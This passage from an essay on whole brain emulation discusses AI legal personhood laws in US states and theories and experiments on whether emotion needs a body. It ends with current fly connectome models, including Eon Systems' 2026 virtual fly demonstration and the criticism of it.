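Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest avoiding the problem by creating only AIs whose moral status is clear. A human emulation would almost certainly violate this policy, because it would behave exactly like a person while experts still disagreed about whether it was conscious. Sandberg thinks this disagreement will not end until someone builds a human emulation and asks whether it is in pain. If he is right, following the policy would also prevent people from getting the evidence that might settle the disagreement.

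### Legal personhood

The law has never limited legal personhood to beings that can think or feel. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes the dominant theory, which defines a legal person as anything that has legal rights or duties, including companies, ships and cities. A rival theory treats legal personhood as a bundle of separate features, such as having fundamental rights or being liable for harm. Under either theory, a state could make an emulation a legal person for some purposes without deciding whether it is conscious.

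Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022. As Liebman quotes it, the law lists "artificial intelligence" with environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects as things that "shall not be granted personhood". The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts, the legislature and other bodies that decide cases or make rules from granting legal personhood to, or recognising it in, eleven categories, which include artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, plants and the weather. North Dakota considered a similar ban but dropped it, and instead adopted a general definition of "person" for reading its statutes.

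Utah's chapter defines a human being as "a member of the species classified as Homo sapiens", which an emulation is not. The chapter does not define artificial intelligence. A lawyer for the Tuesday emulation could argue that its intelligence is not artificial because it comes from a natural brain. A court would more likely call it artificial because it is a program that people made and run on a computer. If the lawyer won that point, the state could call the emulation an inanimate object, though this describes the computer better than the mind running on it. The last category, "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being", would not help the state, because taxonomic domains classify living things. An emulation would probably fall under the ban, but the wording is open to dispute.

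The lawyer might do better to argue that the emulation is Ana, particularly if the scan had destroyed her brain. Ana is already a legal person, so the court would not have to grant personhood. But the law forbids courts to recognise personhood in artificial intelligence as well as to grant it, which seems to block the argument unless the court first accepts that the emulation is not artificial intelligence. Companies keep their legal personhood, which Liebman thinks shows that such laws follow political values rather than a consistent theory. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), from an organisation that campaigns for animals' legal rights, asks a Utah court to find the law vague and unconstitutional.

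Legislators in other states have proposed similar measures. The Missouri House's *HB 721* repeats most of Utah's list. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) quotes the sponsor, Cody Maynard, as saying that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would". His main worry was that companies would blame their software for accidents. *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (Eger, 2026) reports that most of the legislature's attempts to regulate AI had stalled by June. In September a Kentucky representative, Adrielle Camuel, announced a bill with a similar purpose. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that it would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. These sponsors had chatbots and self-driving cars in mind rather than brain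 emulations.

States could deny emulations legal personhood and still punish cruelty to them, as they do with animals. A 2025 Ohio bill might make that harder. According to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*, the bill would declare AI systems to be "nonsentient entities", and its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants their legal status to be beyond question "no matter how sophisticated" they become. If a court counted an emulation as an AI system, the law would treat it as unable to suffer, even if scientists later discovered that it could.

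## Theories and experiments on what drives emotion

Trying to spare an emulation pain, fear or grief, for example with a virtual painkiller, is worthwhile only if it can feel them. Engineers plan to emulate the brain but only simulate the body, so an emulation might lack something that emotions need. Psychologists have argued since the 1880s about how much of an emotion the brain can produce by itself. Some of their evidence comes from people whose injuries have cut the brain off from much of the body.

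### James and Cannon

In 1884 William James proposed that the sight of a bear directly causes bodily changes, such as a pounding heart and tense muscles, and that the feeling of those changes *is* the fear. This reverses the common view that we feel afraid first and run as a result. James asked readers to imagine a strong emotion and then subtract every feeling of its bodily symptoms, and he thought that only a cold, neutral judgement would remain. The Danish physician Carl Lange published a similar theory a year later, with more emphasis on the blood vessels.

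Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, divides the James–Lange theory into three steps: an event changes the body, the brain senses the changes, and sensing them produces the feeling. Rolls objects that this leaves out what matters most, which is why some events make us run and others do not. Someone who would run from a bear in the wild stays where she is when she sees one behind bars at a zoo, so her brain must tell the two situations apart before her heart speeds up. The brain therefore starts the process even on James's theory, though this doesn't refute his claim about where the feeling comes from.

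In 1927 the physiologist Walter Cannon attacked the theory. He had removed the sympathetic nervous system, which speeds the heart and raises the hair, in cats, and they still behaved as if enraged when a dog barked at them. He also argued that the body reacts in much the same way in fear and rage, and too slowly to be the source of either. He and his student Philip Bard proposed that structures deep in the brain produce the feeling and the bodily reaction at the same time, so neither depends on the other.

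Later research counted against parts of Cannon's case. The review *Understanding Emotions* notes that Paul Ekman and others found in 1983 that bodily reactions do differ between emotions. Hormones can also change how people feel. Injecting cholecystokinin, a hormone the gut releases during digestion, can cause a panic attack, and cortisol affects anxiety. But these hormones might act directly on the brain, so the injections do not show that panic is the perception of a pounding heart.

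The cats are weak evidence against James's theory, because it is about feeling and Cannon could observe only behaviour. If Cannon was right, an emulated brain with no body could be afraid. On James's theory, it could judge that it was in danger but would lack the feelings that make this judgement fear.

### People with spinal cord injuries

The spinal cord carries commands from the brain to the body below the neck and sensations back. A complete injury interrupts both below the damaged point, so someone injured at the neck loses feeling and movement in more of the body than someone injured at the waist. James's theory predicts that people with these injuries will have weaker emotions, especially if the injury is high, while Cannon's predicts no change.

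Hohmann (1966), in *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, tested this by interviewing 25 men who had injured their spinal cords two to 17 years earlier, five at each of five levels from the neck to the base of the spine. He asked each man to recall a notable emotional experience from before the injury and a comparable one from after it, and to say how the feelings differed. Twenty said their anger had weakened, 18 their fear, and 24 their sexual excitement. All five men with neck injuries reported less fear, four of them much less, while none of the five with injuries at the base of the spine did.

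Some of the men described almost exactly what James had imagined. One still shouted and swore when he saw an injustice, because he had learned that people would otherwise take advantage of him, but he called it "a mental kind of anger". Another had dropped a lit cigarette in bed where he could not easily reach it. He knew he might burn to death, and was surprised that he did not feel afraid.

Twenty-three of the men, with injuries at every level, said that they now wept or choked up more easily at goodbyes, in church or during a touching film. This result doesn't fit, because a loss of bodily feeling should not make anyone more sentimental. Hohmann suggested that the men might be mildly depressed, or that coming to terms with their injuries had made them more sensitive to tender feelings. If the injury could change this emotion for reasons unrelated to nerve signals, it could have changed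 anger and fear in the same way.

The method is also open to doubt. The men were comparing a present feeling with one they might have last had 17 years before. Hohmann, a paraplegic, already expected patients with high injuries to have weaker emotions, and he conducted the interviews himself. An earlier interviewer, J. W. McKelligott, had spoken to some of the same men and found few changes. These men told Hohmann that they had not been frank with McKelligott because they didn't want him to think them odd. They may have trusted a fellow paraplegic more, but they may also have told each interviewer what he seemed to expect.

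Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal cord lesions, peripheral feedback, and intensities of emotional feelings*, repeated the study with more safeguards. They recruited 37 patients whose injuries were at most nine years old, and trained interviewers to treat James's and Cannon's kinds of theory as equally plausible. Patients completed a questionnaire about each of two memories instead of comparing the memories directly. Some statements described the body, such as "My hands were shaky", and others described thoughts and urges, such as wanting to say something hurtful.

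Only 23 patients could remember comparable frightening experiences from before and after their injury. Their average score for bodily feelings was 7.6 both times, while their score for thoughts and urges rose from 10.8 to 13.1. Among the 32 who could compare experiences of anger, neither score changed significantly. Bermond and colleagues also asked the patients directly whether the feeling of fear had become more or less intense. Twelve said more, five said less and 19 reported no change. Even the 14 patients with neck injuries showed no sign of an overall decline.

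The rise in the score for thoughts and urges is weaker evidence against James than it looks, because the man with "a mental kind of anger" would presumably have agreed that he wanted to say something hurtful and so scored highly. The direct ratings of intensity are more relevant, but they still rely on memory, and people are easily swayed about their own feelings. When the interviewers explained at the end that most theories of emotion give bodily feedback a role, about 20% of the patients changed their minds about how their emotions had altered.

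The unchanged bodily score is also odd, since these patients could no longer feel much of their bodies. Bermond and colleagues report that some patients described emotional sensations in parts where they should have felt nothing, much as an amputee may feel a missing hand. If that is right, a brain that learned its emotions in a body can fill in some of the bodily feeling by itself, and an emulation of that brain would be able to do the same.

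In 1988 the psychologist Kathleen Chwalisz and two colleagues compared people with spinal injuries with two other groups: people who had no disability, and wheelchair users whose spinal cords were intact. The second comparison helps separate the effects of losing bodily signals from those of living with a disability. The people with spinal injuries still reported strong emotions, and many thought some of these had grown stronger since the injury. Chwalisz and her colleagues concluded that people don't need to sense bodily arousal to feel an emotion, though sensing it may intensify what they feel.

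Researchers can avoid relying on memory by provoking emotions during the experiment. Prieto Sánchez, Cobos and colleagues (2002), in *Revisiting the James versus Cannon debate on emotion*, showed pleasant and unpleasant photographs to 19 people with spinal injuries and 19 people without them, matched for sex, age and education. The two groups gave the photographs similar ratings for pleasantness and arousal, and in both groups the heart slowed more for unpleasant pictures than for pleasant ones. This is the best evidence of the four studies against a general loss of emotion, but photographs are a mild provocation, and a study with only 19 people in each group could easily miss a small difference.

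Some later results are more favourable to James. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses an experiment by Pistoia and colleagues in which people with complete spinal injuries recognised emotional expressions in faces as well as other people did, but had difficulty judging their own emotions when they looked at frightening or infuriating scenes. Bodily signals might therefore matter more for feeling an emotion than for recognising one in someone else, although the results could also differ because one task was harder than the other.

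All these studies are limited by the fact that the participants' brains were still connected to their bodies. A spinal injury spares the face and its nerves, as well as the vagus nerve, which runs between the brain and the heart, lungs and gut without passing through the spinal cord. The bloodstream also still carries hormones to the brain. Together, the studies make it unlikely that intense feeling depends on signals through the spinal cord, but an emulation with no body would lose all the other routes too.

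### Signals from the lungs and the heart

A woman known as S.M. has a rare genetic condition that destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. She showed no fear when researchers took her to a pet shop full of snakes and spiders, led her through a haunted house and played her horror films. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked her and two other people with the same damage to take a single breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which briefly makes people feel they are suffocating. S.M. gestured frantically at the mask and cried for help. All three patients had panic attacks, compared with three of 12 people without brain damage.

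The experiment shows that a signal from inside the body can cause terror in someone who stays calm around snakes. In the equation for the emulated brain, b(t), the bodily input, produced an emotion that x(t), the sensory input, could not. Because the amygdala was missing, the two kinds of input must affect fear by partly different routes through the brain. A brain model that responded normally to frightening sights might therefore still respond wrongly to suffocation. Simulating the movement of the chest would not be enough to reproduce the effect, because carbon dioxide also makes the blood more acidic, which brain cells detect directly.

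Feinstein's patients knew they were breathing through a mask, and people can interpret a racing heart in many ways. A mouse's reaction is less likely to depend on what it believes about the experiment. In 2023, Brian Hsueh and colleagues reported a way to control a mouse's heartbeat with light. They used a virus to make the heart muscle sensitive to light and fitted the mice with small vests whose lamps shone through the skin. They could then raise the heart rate from its usual 660 or so beats a minute to 900, without using drugs or putting wires in the brain.

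The faster heartbeat made the mice more cautious, but only in risky surroundings. They spent less time on the exposed parts of a maze and were less willing to press a lever for water when pressing it sometimes gave them a shock. They did not avoid a chamber where their hearts had been racing. They probably would have avoided it if the racing were unpleasant in itself. When Hsueh and colleagues suppressed activity in the posterior insula, a brain region that receives signals from inside the body, the faster heartbeat affected the animals' behaviour much less.

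This is expected if the brain combines information about the heart with information about the surroundings. It fits less well with a simple version of James's theory, in which a racing heart should feel much the same everywhere. Mice cannot report feelings, so a mouse that avoids open spaces might be afraid or might only behave as if it were.

Breathing has a different effect. When mice hear a warning that they have learned to associate with a shock, they freeze and breathe about four times a second. In *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation*, researchers disrupted the route by which this rhythm reaches the front of the brain. The mice still froze, but for less time. In these animals the brain seems to have started the fearful behaviour and the body helped to keep it going, so James and Cannon each described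 part of that loop.

Research on people is harder to interpret because experimenters seldom control an organ so precisely. In 2025 Leah Banellis and colleagues reported recording stomach rhythms and activity throughout the brain in more than 200 people. Those whose brain activity was more closely synchronized with their stomach rhythm tended to have more anxiety, depression and stress. The study does not show whether distress alters the link between stomach and brain or the link contributes to distress. It therefore does not establish that an emulation needs a stomach to be anxious.

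### Emotions from an electrode

In 1999 Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues described a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. Surgeons had implanted electrodes deep in her brain to treat her stiffness and tremor. When doctors switched on an electrode contact about two millimetres below the ones that relieved her symptoms, she looked sad within seconds. She began to cry, said she no longer wanted to live, and talked of guilt and worthlessness. She recovered within about a minute and a half after the doctors turned off the current, and was unusually cheerful for the next few minutes.

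Nothing sad had happened to her. An emulation could presumably despair in the same way if a person or an error changed a few numbers in its state, s(t). The despair would be no less unpleasant for lacking a reason, since the woman's sorrow seems to have been as bad while it lasted as sorrow about something real.

People who don't know what caused an emotion sometimes supply a reason afterwards. In 1998 Itzhak Fried and colleagues described a 16-year-old girl with epilepsy who laughed and felt amused whenever they stimulated a small area near the top of her left frontal lobe. When asked why she was laughing, she named whatever was in front of her, such as a picture of a horse or the doctors standing around. An emulation could likewise give a sincere but mistaken explanation of its own mood.

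The body may still have contributed to the feelings in these cases, because both patients had bodies and the current changed those too. The woman slumped and wept within seconds, and James could say that she felt sad because she was weeping. Stimulation can also change the body without changing feelings. In 2020 Cory Inman and colleagues reported that stimulating the amygdala in nine epilepsy patients made their skin sweat and their hearts slow, yet the patients rarely reported any emotion. So bodily changes of that kind are not enough by themselves to produce a feeling, and an electrode in the right part of the brain can produce one without an event to match it. We can't tell from either finding whether a brain with no body could have the feeling.

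In a study published in 2025, Isaac Kauvar and colleagues tracked an emotion as it developed by puffing air at the eyes of mice and of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. In both species, a burst of activity spread through the brain, followed by slower activity that lingered. Patients blinked at each puff and kept closing their eyes protectively afterwards. A low dose of the anaesthetic ketamine left the reflex blink intact but weakened the lingering reaction, and the puffs no longer bothered the patients much. An emulation that copied only the quick response would blink correctly but might not feel annoyed.

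### What causes an emotion and what belongs to it

These experiments mostly test what causes emotion. An experimenter changes a heartbeat or an electrical current and observes the effect on the emotion. Whether the heartbeat is *part* of the emotion is a question about constitution, and it can have a different answer. Smoke can cause a cough without being part of it, whereas both hands are part of a handshake, which cannot exist without either of them.

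James identified an emotion with the *feeling* of bodily changes, though he is often read as making the changes themselves part of the emotion. The brain might have that feeling whether the signals come from a real heart, a simulated one or somewhere else. So if a brain model receives the signals that a racing heart would send, James's theory gives no reason to think that the emotion also requires a heart that pumps blood. Seth's argument that feeling belongs to living things would give such a reason, but it is about consciousness in general.

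Bermond and colleagues mention some experiments that support this weaker reading. People who have just exercised react more strongly to whatever provokes them next, which seems to show that arousal contributes to emotion. But Stuart Valins found in 1966 that a false heartbeat had a similar effect. He showed his subjects pictures while playing sounds through a loudspeaker, and told them the sounds were their own heartbeats. Their reactions followed the sounds, and so depended on what they believed about their hearts, or on how closely they attended to the pictures.

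A thing's cause can also help determine what kind of thing it is, even if the cause isn't part of it. If the sun caused one of two physically identical patches of red skin and a lamp caused the other, only the first is sunburn. Some philosophers think emotions are like this, so that a state is grief for someone, rather than general misery, partly because of how it came about. On this view, the woman with the electrode felt sad, but not about anything.

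### Evaluation and concepts

Appraisal theorists answer Rolls's question about the bear by saying they think a person's evaluation of an event sets off the emotion. The psychologist Richard Lazarus and his colleagues tested this in the 1960s with a film of a painful initiation rite. They played the same pictures with different soundtracks to change how viewers interpreted them. Viewers who heard a commentary that dwelt on the pain sweated more than those who heard one that played it down or described the rite with scientific detachment.

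If appraisal drives emotion, an emulation that copied Ana's memories and concerns could well have emotions like hers, because it would evaluate events much as she would. But the viewers' bodies also reacted, and the experiment doesn't show that the viewers would have felt the same without those reactions.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion gives the body a larger role. According to Barrett, the brain constantly predicts the body's needs and senses its condition, which produces a background feeling that is more or less pleasant and more or less stirred up. The brain turns that feeling into fear or anger by applying a concept learned from other people, so one person can experience a racing heart as stage fright and another as excitement.

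A 1962 experiment by Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer supports the general idea. They injected students with adrenaline and left each with an actor who behaved either playfully or angrily. Students who didn't know what the drug would do tended to pick up the actor's mood more than those who had been warned, apparently because they interpreted their pounding hearts as emotion. Later attempts to repeat the experiment gave mixed results. Barrett's theory has better support from a 2018 analysis of about 200 studies, in which Erika Siegel, Barrett and colleagues found no pattern of bodily change that reliably distinguished any one emotion from the others. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to make an emulation feel fear by copying a single bodily "signature" of fear.

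People also differ in how much attention they pay to their bodies. In work described by Bermond and colleagues, Peter Tyrer asked healthy volunteers how they judged their own anxiety, then gave them drugs that mimic some effects of adrenaline. Only those who said they went by their bodily symptoms became anxious. Bermond and colleagues conclude that bodily feedback intensifies an emotion when the person treats that feedback as important. If they are right, how much an emulation's emotions depended on its simulated heart would vary with the person scanned.

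### Emotions that involve the surroundings

Some philosophers think part of an emotion lies outside the brain and body. In 2009, Paul Griffiths and Andrea Scarantino defended a situated view, which describes emotions as ways of dealing with other people, who help shape the emotions as they unfold. They use sulking as an example. A man who sulks after a quarrel is pressuring his partner to make amends, and how his sulk develops depends on whether she coaxes him, ignores him or walks out.

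The best-known evidence concerns facial expression. In 1979 Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston watched bowlers and found that those who had just scored a strike seldom smiled while facing the pins but often smiled when they turned to their friends. Smiling depended more on company than on success. This shows that other people influence how someone expresses an emotion. It does not by itself show that the friends are part of the bowler's happiness rather than a cause of her smile, and a bowler who practises alone can presumably still be pleased with a strike.

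Other people may still be necessary for emotions to develop normally. An emulation that woke with fifty years of Ana's habits would already know how to sulk, but in an empty world nobody would respond. After a few months of this, its anger might change into a less familiar emotion.

On a separate view, what an emotion is about depends partly on the person's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a substance other than H₂O. He argued that its inhabitants' word "water" refers to that substance, even if their brains exactly match ours. If thoughts and emotions work the same way, someone on that planet who is afraid of drowning in water and her double on Earth are afraid of different things, even though they feel exactly the same.

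### Fear of a virtual dog

Suppose the Tuesday emulation of Ana goes for a walk in a virtual park. A large virtual dog bares its teeth and charges at her. Her simulated heart races, she looks for something to climb, and she later says she was terrified. Is this really fear, and is it fear of a dog?

Living people already react to virtual dogs. Therapists use virtual reality headsets to treat phobias, and patients' hearts race even though they know they are standing in a clinic. The philosopher Kendall Walton would doubt that this is ordinary fear. In 1978 he described a man called Charles who shrinks in his seat as a green slime on a cinema screen comes towards him. Charles doesn't believe he is in danger and doesn't try to leave. Walton called Charles's state "quasi-fear".

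Unlike Charles, the emulation has a body in the same world as the thing it fears. The virtual dog can knock it down, and if the program models injuries, the bite will hurt and leave a wound. An appraisal theorist would therefore call this ordinary, well-founded fear. If the operator had made the dog harmless and the emulation knew it, the fear would be closer to a phobia, real but out of proportion to the danger.

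James's theory depends on whether the emulation feels its heart race, which it can if a simulated heart is connected to the brain model. Cannon's theory does not require the heart. Barrett's requires a background feeling and the concept of fear, which the emulation has from Ana. On the situated view, the surroundings must respond to the emulation. The park may do this quite well, since the dog reacts to what the emulation does and its owner might call it off. A recording of a dog that ran the same way whatever the emulation did would do worse. All of these verdicts assume that an emulation can have feelings.

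Whether the fear is about a *dog* is harder to answer. Ana learned the word from biological dogs. If a word's meaning depends on the things people learned it from, the emulation's first thought, "That's a dog", is false, although its thought that the thing is about to hurt it may well be true. After years in the park, it might come to use "dog" for the virtual animals too. Chalmers argued in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual objects are real objects made of computation, so on his view the emulation is afraid of something that exists but isn't a biological dog.

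None of this should make much difference to the emulation while it is running away. The dog's nature might decide whether "afraid of a dog" is the right description, but either way the fear has the same causes, involves the same readiness to climb and feels the same, if it feels like anything. The facts matter more for grief. If the operator falsely tells the emulation that Ana's husband has died, its sorrow is real, but it is mourning a death that never happened and would have good reason to resent the lie.

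### Whether a generic body would do

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a dispute about how much of the original body an emulation would need. Some people want that body rebuilt with some accuracy. They argue that learned movements fit the length of a person's limbs, the weight they carry and the strength of their muscles, so someone who woke in a standard body might no longer be able to dance or sign her name. Hormones and other chemicals from the body also constantly affect the brain, so copying someone's usual temperament and drives might mean copying her internal chemistry.

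Others reply that a person's lasting traits are stored in the brain, while hormone levels and moods are temporary. They point out that patients lose limbs, receive new organs or hear through an artificial cochlea without becoming someone else. The brain also has orderly maps of the skin, the muscles and the visual field, which should make it easier to connect a new body. On this view, an adequate body only has to let the emulation act on a world and sense the results, if the emulation can adapt.

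That last condition could be hard to meet. An emulation with fixed connections could not get used to anything, including longer arms or a faster pulse. It might always feel unwell in a body that would have seemed strange to the original person for only a week.

Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, go further and argue that even an uploaded person would need a body, though not necessarily a human one. They observe that no clean boundary separates the brain regions for sensing and moving from those for higher thought, and that people build abstract ideas on bodily ones, as when they say that prices are "going up". Their evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that an emulator can't leave out the body-related parts of the *brain*, which a paralysed person still has, and expect the rest to think normally.

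They also say that an emulation would no longer need oxygen or food, which is true of its survival but perhaps not of its emotions. Carbon dioxide made Feinstein's patients panic, and a brain copied from a living person would still contain the cells that detect it. Someone would have to choose the carbon dioxide level that those cells detect. If the program gave them the wrong value, the emulation might feel that it was suffocating even though it did not need air.

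Linssen and Lemmens think that engineers could supply nerve signals fairly easily, because the code at the edge of the nervous system is simple and well understood. Hormones would be harder, because they reach the brain through the blood and act in many places at once. Lifeboat Foundation's *Reexamining the neurobiological correlates of subjective experience for whole-brain emulation (slides)*, from a talk at a 2025 workshop in Stockholm, stresses that processes other than neurons' electrical activity may affect experience, and that these processes operate over anything from milliseconds to years. An emulation could therefore pass a ten-minute test even if it lacked the slower processes.

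The table lists what the experiments suggest a simulated body and world should provide. The last column is a guess at what might go wrong, based on living people and animals.

| Source | What the program would have to model | Likely result of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | A pulse that the brain model can change and sense | Danger that it recognises but that alarms it less |
| Lungs and blood gases | Breathing rhythm, and carbon dioxide acting on the brain | No panic at suffocation, or constant panic if the value is wrong |
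| Hormones and gut | Levels that change over minutes, days and years, and their effects on brain cells | A flat or unfamiliar temperament |
| Muscles, face and skin | Movement, touch and pain | Anger or desire that is more like a thought |
| Surroundings | Things that can help or harm it, and people who respond | Emotions with little to be about except memories |

The two sides in Zanichelli and colleagues argue mainly about identity, and neither is quite right about emotions. Hormones can affect lasting traits as well as passing moods. An overactive thyroid can make someone anxious and irritable for years, and treatment can reverse it, so a lasting feature of her temperament may be set outside the brain. But engineers might only need to know how much hormone her thyroid released and when, which doctors can measure with blood tests, rather than rebuild it cell by cell.

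A generic body with some personal settings would therefore probably be enough for an emulation to have most human emotions, if it can have any. The spinal injury studies suggest that people can lose much of their bodily feedback and keep a full emotional life. For an emulation of Ana to have her particular emotions, it would also need her hormone levels, resting pulse and perhaps her bad knee. A brain scan would not contain all of these, so the technicians would also have to collect her medical records before they began.

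Zanichelli and colleagues hope that better software for simulating bodies will let researchers settle the dispute by experiment. Experiments could settle part of it. Researchers could run Ana's emulation in several simulated bodies, from a detailed copy of her own to a crude generic one, and ask her family which emulation lost its temper the way she does.

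## What today's emulations of worms and flies show

Engineers have connected models of fly brains to simulated bodies, and in 2026 millions of people saw the results online. Nobody can try out Ana's emulation in different bodies, because nobody can make that emulation yet.

### Worms, flies and mice

A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them. Biologists published the first in 1986, for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Modellers have since used it to build virtual worms that crawl and turn, but no model yet reproduces everything the living worm does.

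In 2024 the FlyWire consortium completed the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. In 2025 a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate about nine million neurons of mouse cortex, but the team based the connections on general data about cell types, not on a scan of one mouse. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, none of these models is yet a whole brain emulation, because nobody has shown that their internal states change as the animal's do.

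### What a wiring diagram may leave out

Most of these models omit neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin, chemicals that adjust how whole circuits respond. These chemicals are part of the reason a hungry fly eats when it tastes sugar but a full one doesn't.

Leaving out neuromodulators matters for emotion because an emotion's components change together, and neuromodulators are one of the main ways a brain changes many circuits at once. A fly model without them might contain the pathway that makes a fly jump away from a shadow, but it would probably lack whatever keeps the fly agitated afterwards.

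Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, treats this as a problem for brain emulation in general and argues against the idea that copying someone's connectome would copy her psychology. A connectome leaves out hormones, neuromodulators and the direct electrical links between some neurons. In the worm, neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse, and in nervous systems generally they can silence a whole circuit or switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts. Drugs can quickly make a person calm, excited or sleepy, probably without changing her connectome, so two brains with the same wiring could be in very different moods.

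A map of the brain's fixed wiring cannot include a passing mood, because in the equation for the emulated brain the wiring belongs to the settings θ and the mood belongs to the state s(t). But adding a starting mood to the wiring would not be enough, because neuromodulators also change how each neuron responds to its inputs. If the model omits them, its update rule F is wrong.

Mandelbaum thinks this means either that consciousness depends on the brain's biology, as Block believes, or that functionalists must look for the mind's causal roles below the level of neurons, perhaps in their biochemistry. The second option would remove what he sees as the main attraction of emulation, that engineers could copy a brain without first understanding it in detail. His argument is strong against anyone who expects a wiring diagram to be enough, but weaker against Sandberg and Bostrom, who already thought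 that modelling the neuromodulators was probably crucial. Still, if he is right, their project will be slower and more expensive.

He also argues that an emulation without feelings might do nothing. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a model that left out the chemistry of feeling might have no desires. It might then have no beliefs either, since a state counts as a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action. Such an emulation would have great computing power, but nobody would know how to direct it.

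The inference from wanting to feeling is weak. A modeller could give a virtual fly a number for hunger and make the fly search harder for sugar as the number rises. The fly would then act on something that works like a desire, whether or not it felt anything. Someone might deny that this is real desire, but it would still drive the fly's behaviour.

### The fly model of Shiu and colleagues

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues tested how much of a fly's behaviour the wiring alone could explain. They turned the FlyWire connectome into a working model by simplifying almost everything else. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that every neuron in the model has the same resting voltage, firing threshold and time constants, although real neurons differ in all of these. Each follows the same equation:

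τ dv/dt = (v₀ − v) + g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage, and g is the combined effect of recent signals from other neurons. The constant τ, about 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. If v reaches the threshold before it leaks away, the neuron fires, resets, and sends a signal to every neuron it connects to. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

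w(i, j) = c × q(j) × N(i, j)

where N(i, j) is the number of synapses from j to i in the connectome, and q(j) is +1 if neuron j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. Software had inferred which neurons do which from microscope images. The constant c is the same for the whole brain, and Shiu and colleagues found a value for it by trial and error.

Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons caused activity to spread to MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube. The model predicted which neurons along the way would matter, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions they tested. Activating bitter-sensing neurons at the same time weakened the feeding response, as it does in real flies. Activating touch-sensing neurons in the antennae excited the neurons that make a fly clean its antennae.

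This is good evidence that wiring carries a lot of information about function. Shiu and colleagues had only one number to adjust for some 50 million synapses, so they could not have tuned the model to give all the right answers. But feeding and grooming are close to reflexes. Mineault also notes that wiring is very similar from fly to fly and determines much of what a fly's brain does, whereas learning matters more in the cortex of mammals. A human connectome might therefore reveal less about the person than a fly's connectome does about the fly.

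The model also has little that could produce or sustain a mood. It doesn't simulate hunger, hormones or learning, and its neurons don't fire until somebody stimulates them, so a mood could not arise on its own. The effect of a signal on a neuron's voltage fades within a fraction of a second, so activity lasts only if a loop of neurons keeps exciting itself.

### The fly in Eon's video

In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks across sand towards banana slices, stops to clean itself, and then eats. Dots representing neurons light up beside it. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and hopes eventually to simulate a human one.

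Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains what happens in the program, which repeats four steps:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg, activates sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model, which is mainly Shiu's, calculates its response to 15 milliseconds of input.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons, which the engineers picked, and turns it into a simple command such as "turn left".
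4. A separate controller carries out the command by moving the joints of a simulated body for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses next.

The engineers had trained the controllers to imitate the movements of real flies, so the brain model never calculates where to put a leg. In a living fly, the nerve cord does most of that calculation.

| Behaviour | What sets it off | Neurons the program reads | What moves the body |
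|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and turning | Taste cues from the food | oDN1 for speed, DNa01 and DNa02 for direction | A trained walking controller |
| Grooming | Virtual dust that activates touch neurons in the antennae | A few neurons linked to antennal grooming | A grooming controller |
| Feeding | Sugar on the legs or feeding tube | MN9 | A feeding routine |
| Escape | A dark shape that grows rapidly | Neurons linked to escape | Nothing yet, because Eon has not added escape to the body |

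Eon acknowledges many of the demonstration's limits. It says its engineers chose the links between neurons and movements by hand, somewhat arbitrarily. More than 1,000 neurons carry signals from a living fly's brain to its nerve cord, and the demonstration uses only a handful. Eon calls the activity in the visual system "decorative" because it hardly affects what the simulated fly does. Hormones, learning and internal states such as hunger and arousal are largely missing. The company also says its results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. It compares the neurons it chose to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let an observer predict where the car will go without simulating its engine.

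Critics objected that the video would look much the same without the brain model. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests replacing the model with a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The script would only have to choose between movements, since the controllers already contain them. This is a real case of the black box problem, with a script that a programmer could write in an afternoon instead of Block's lookup table, which nobody could build.

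Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the body could hide the brain model's mistakes. If the model sends a badly timed signal, the walking controller will still turn it into a normal step, and even random signals might produce movement that looks like fly behaviour. The surroundings are also so simple that the fly may have only one sensible thing to do at each moment. According to Carboncopies, the glowing neurons in the video belong to a separate model of the fly's visual system, not to the model that steers the body.

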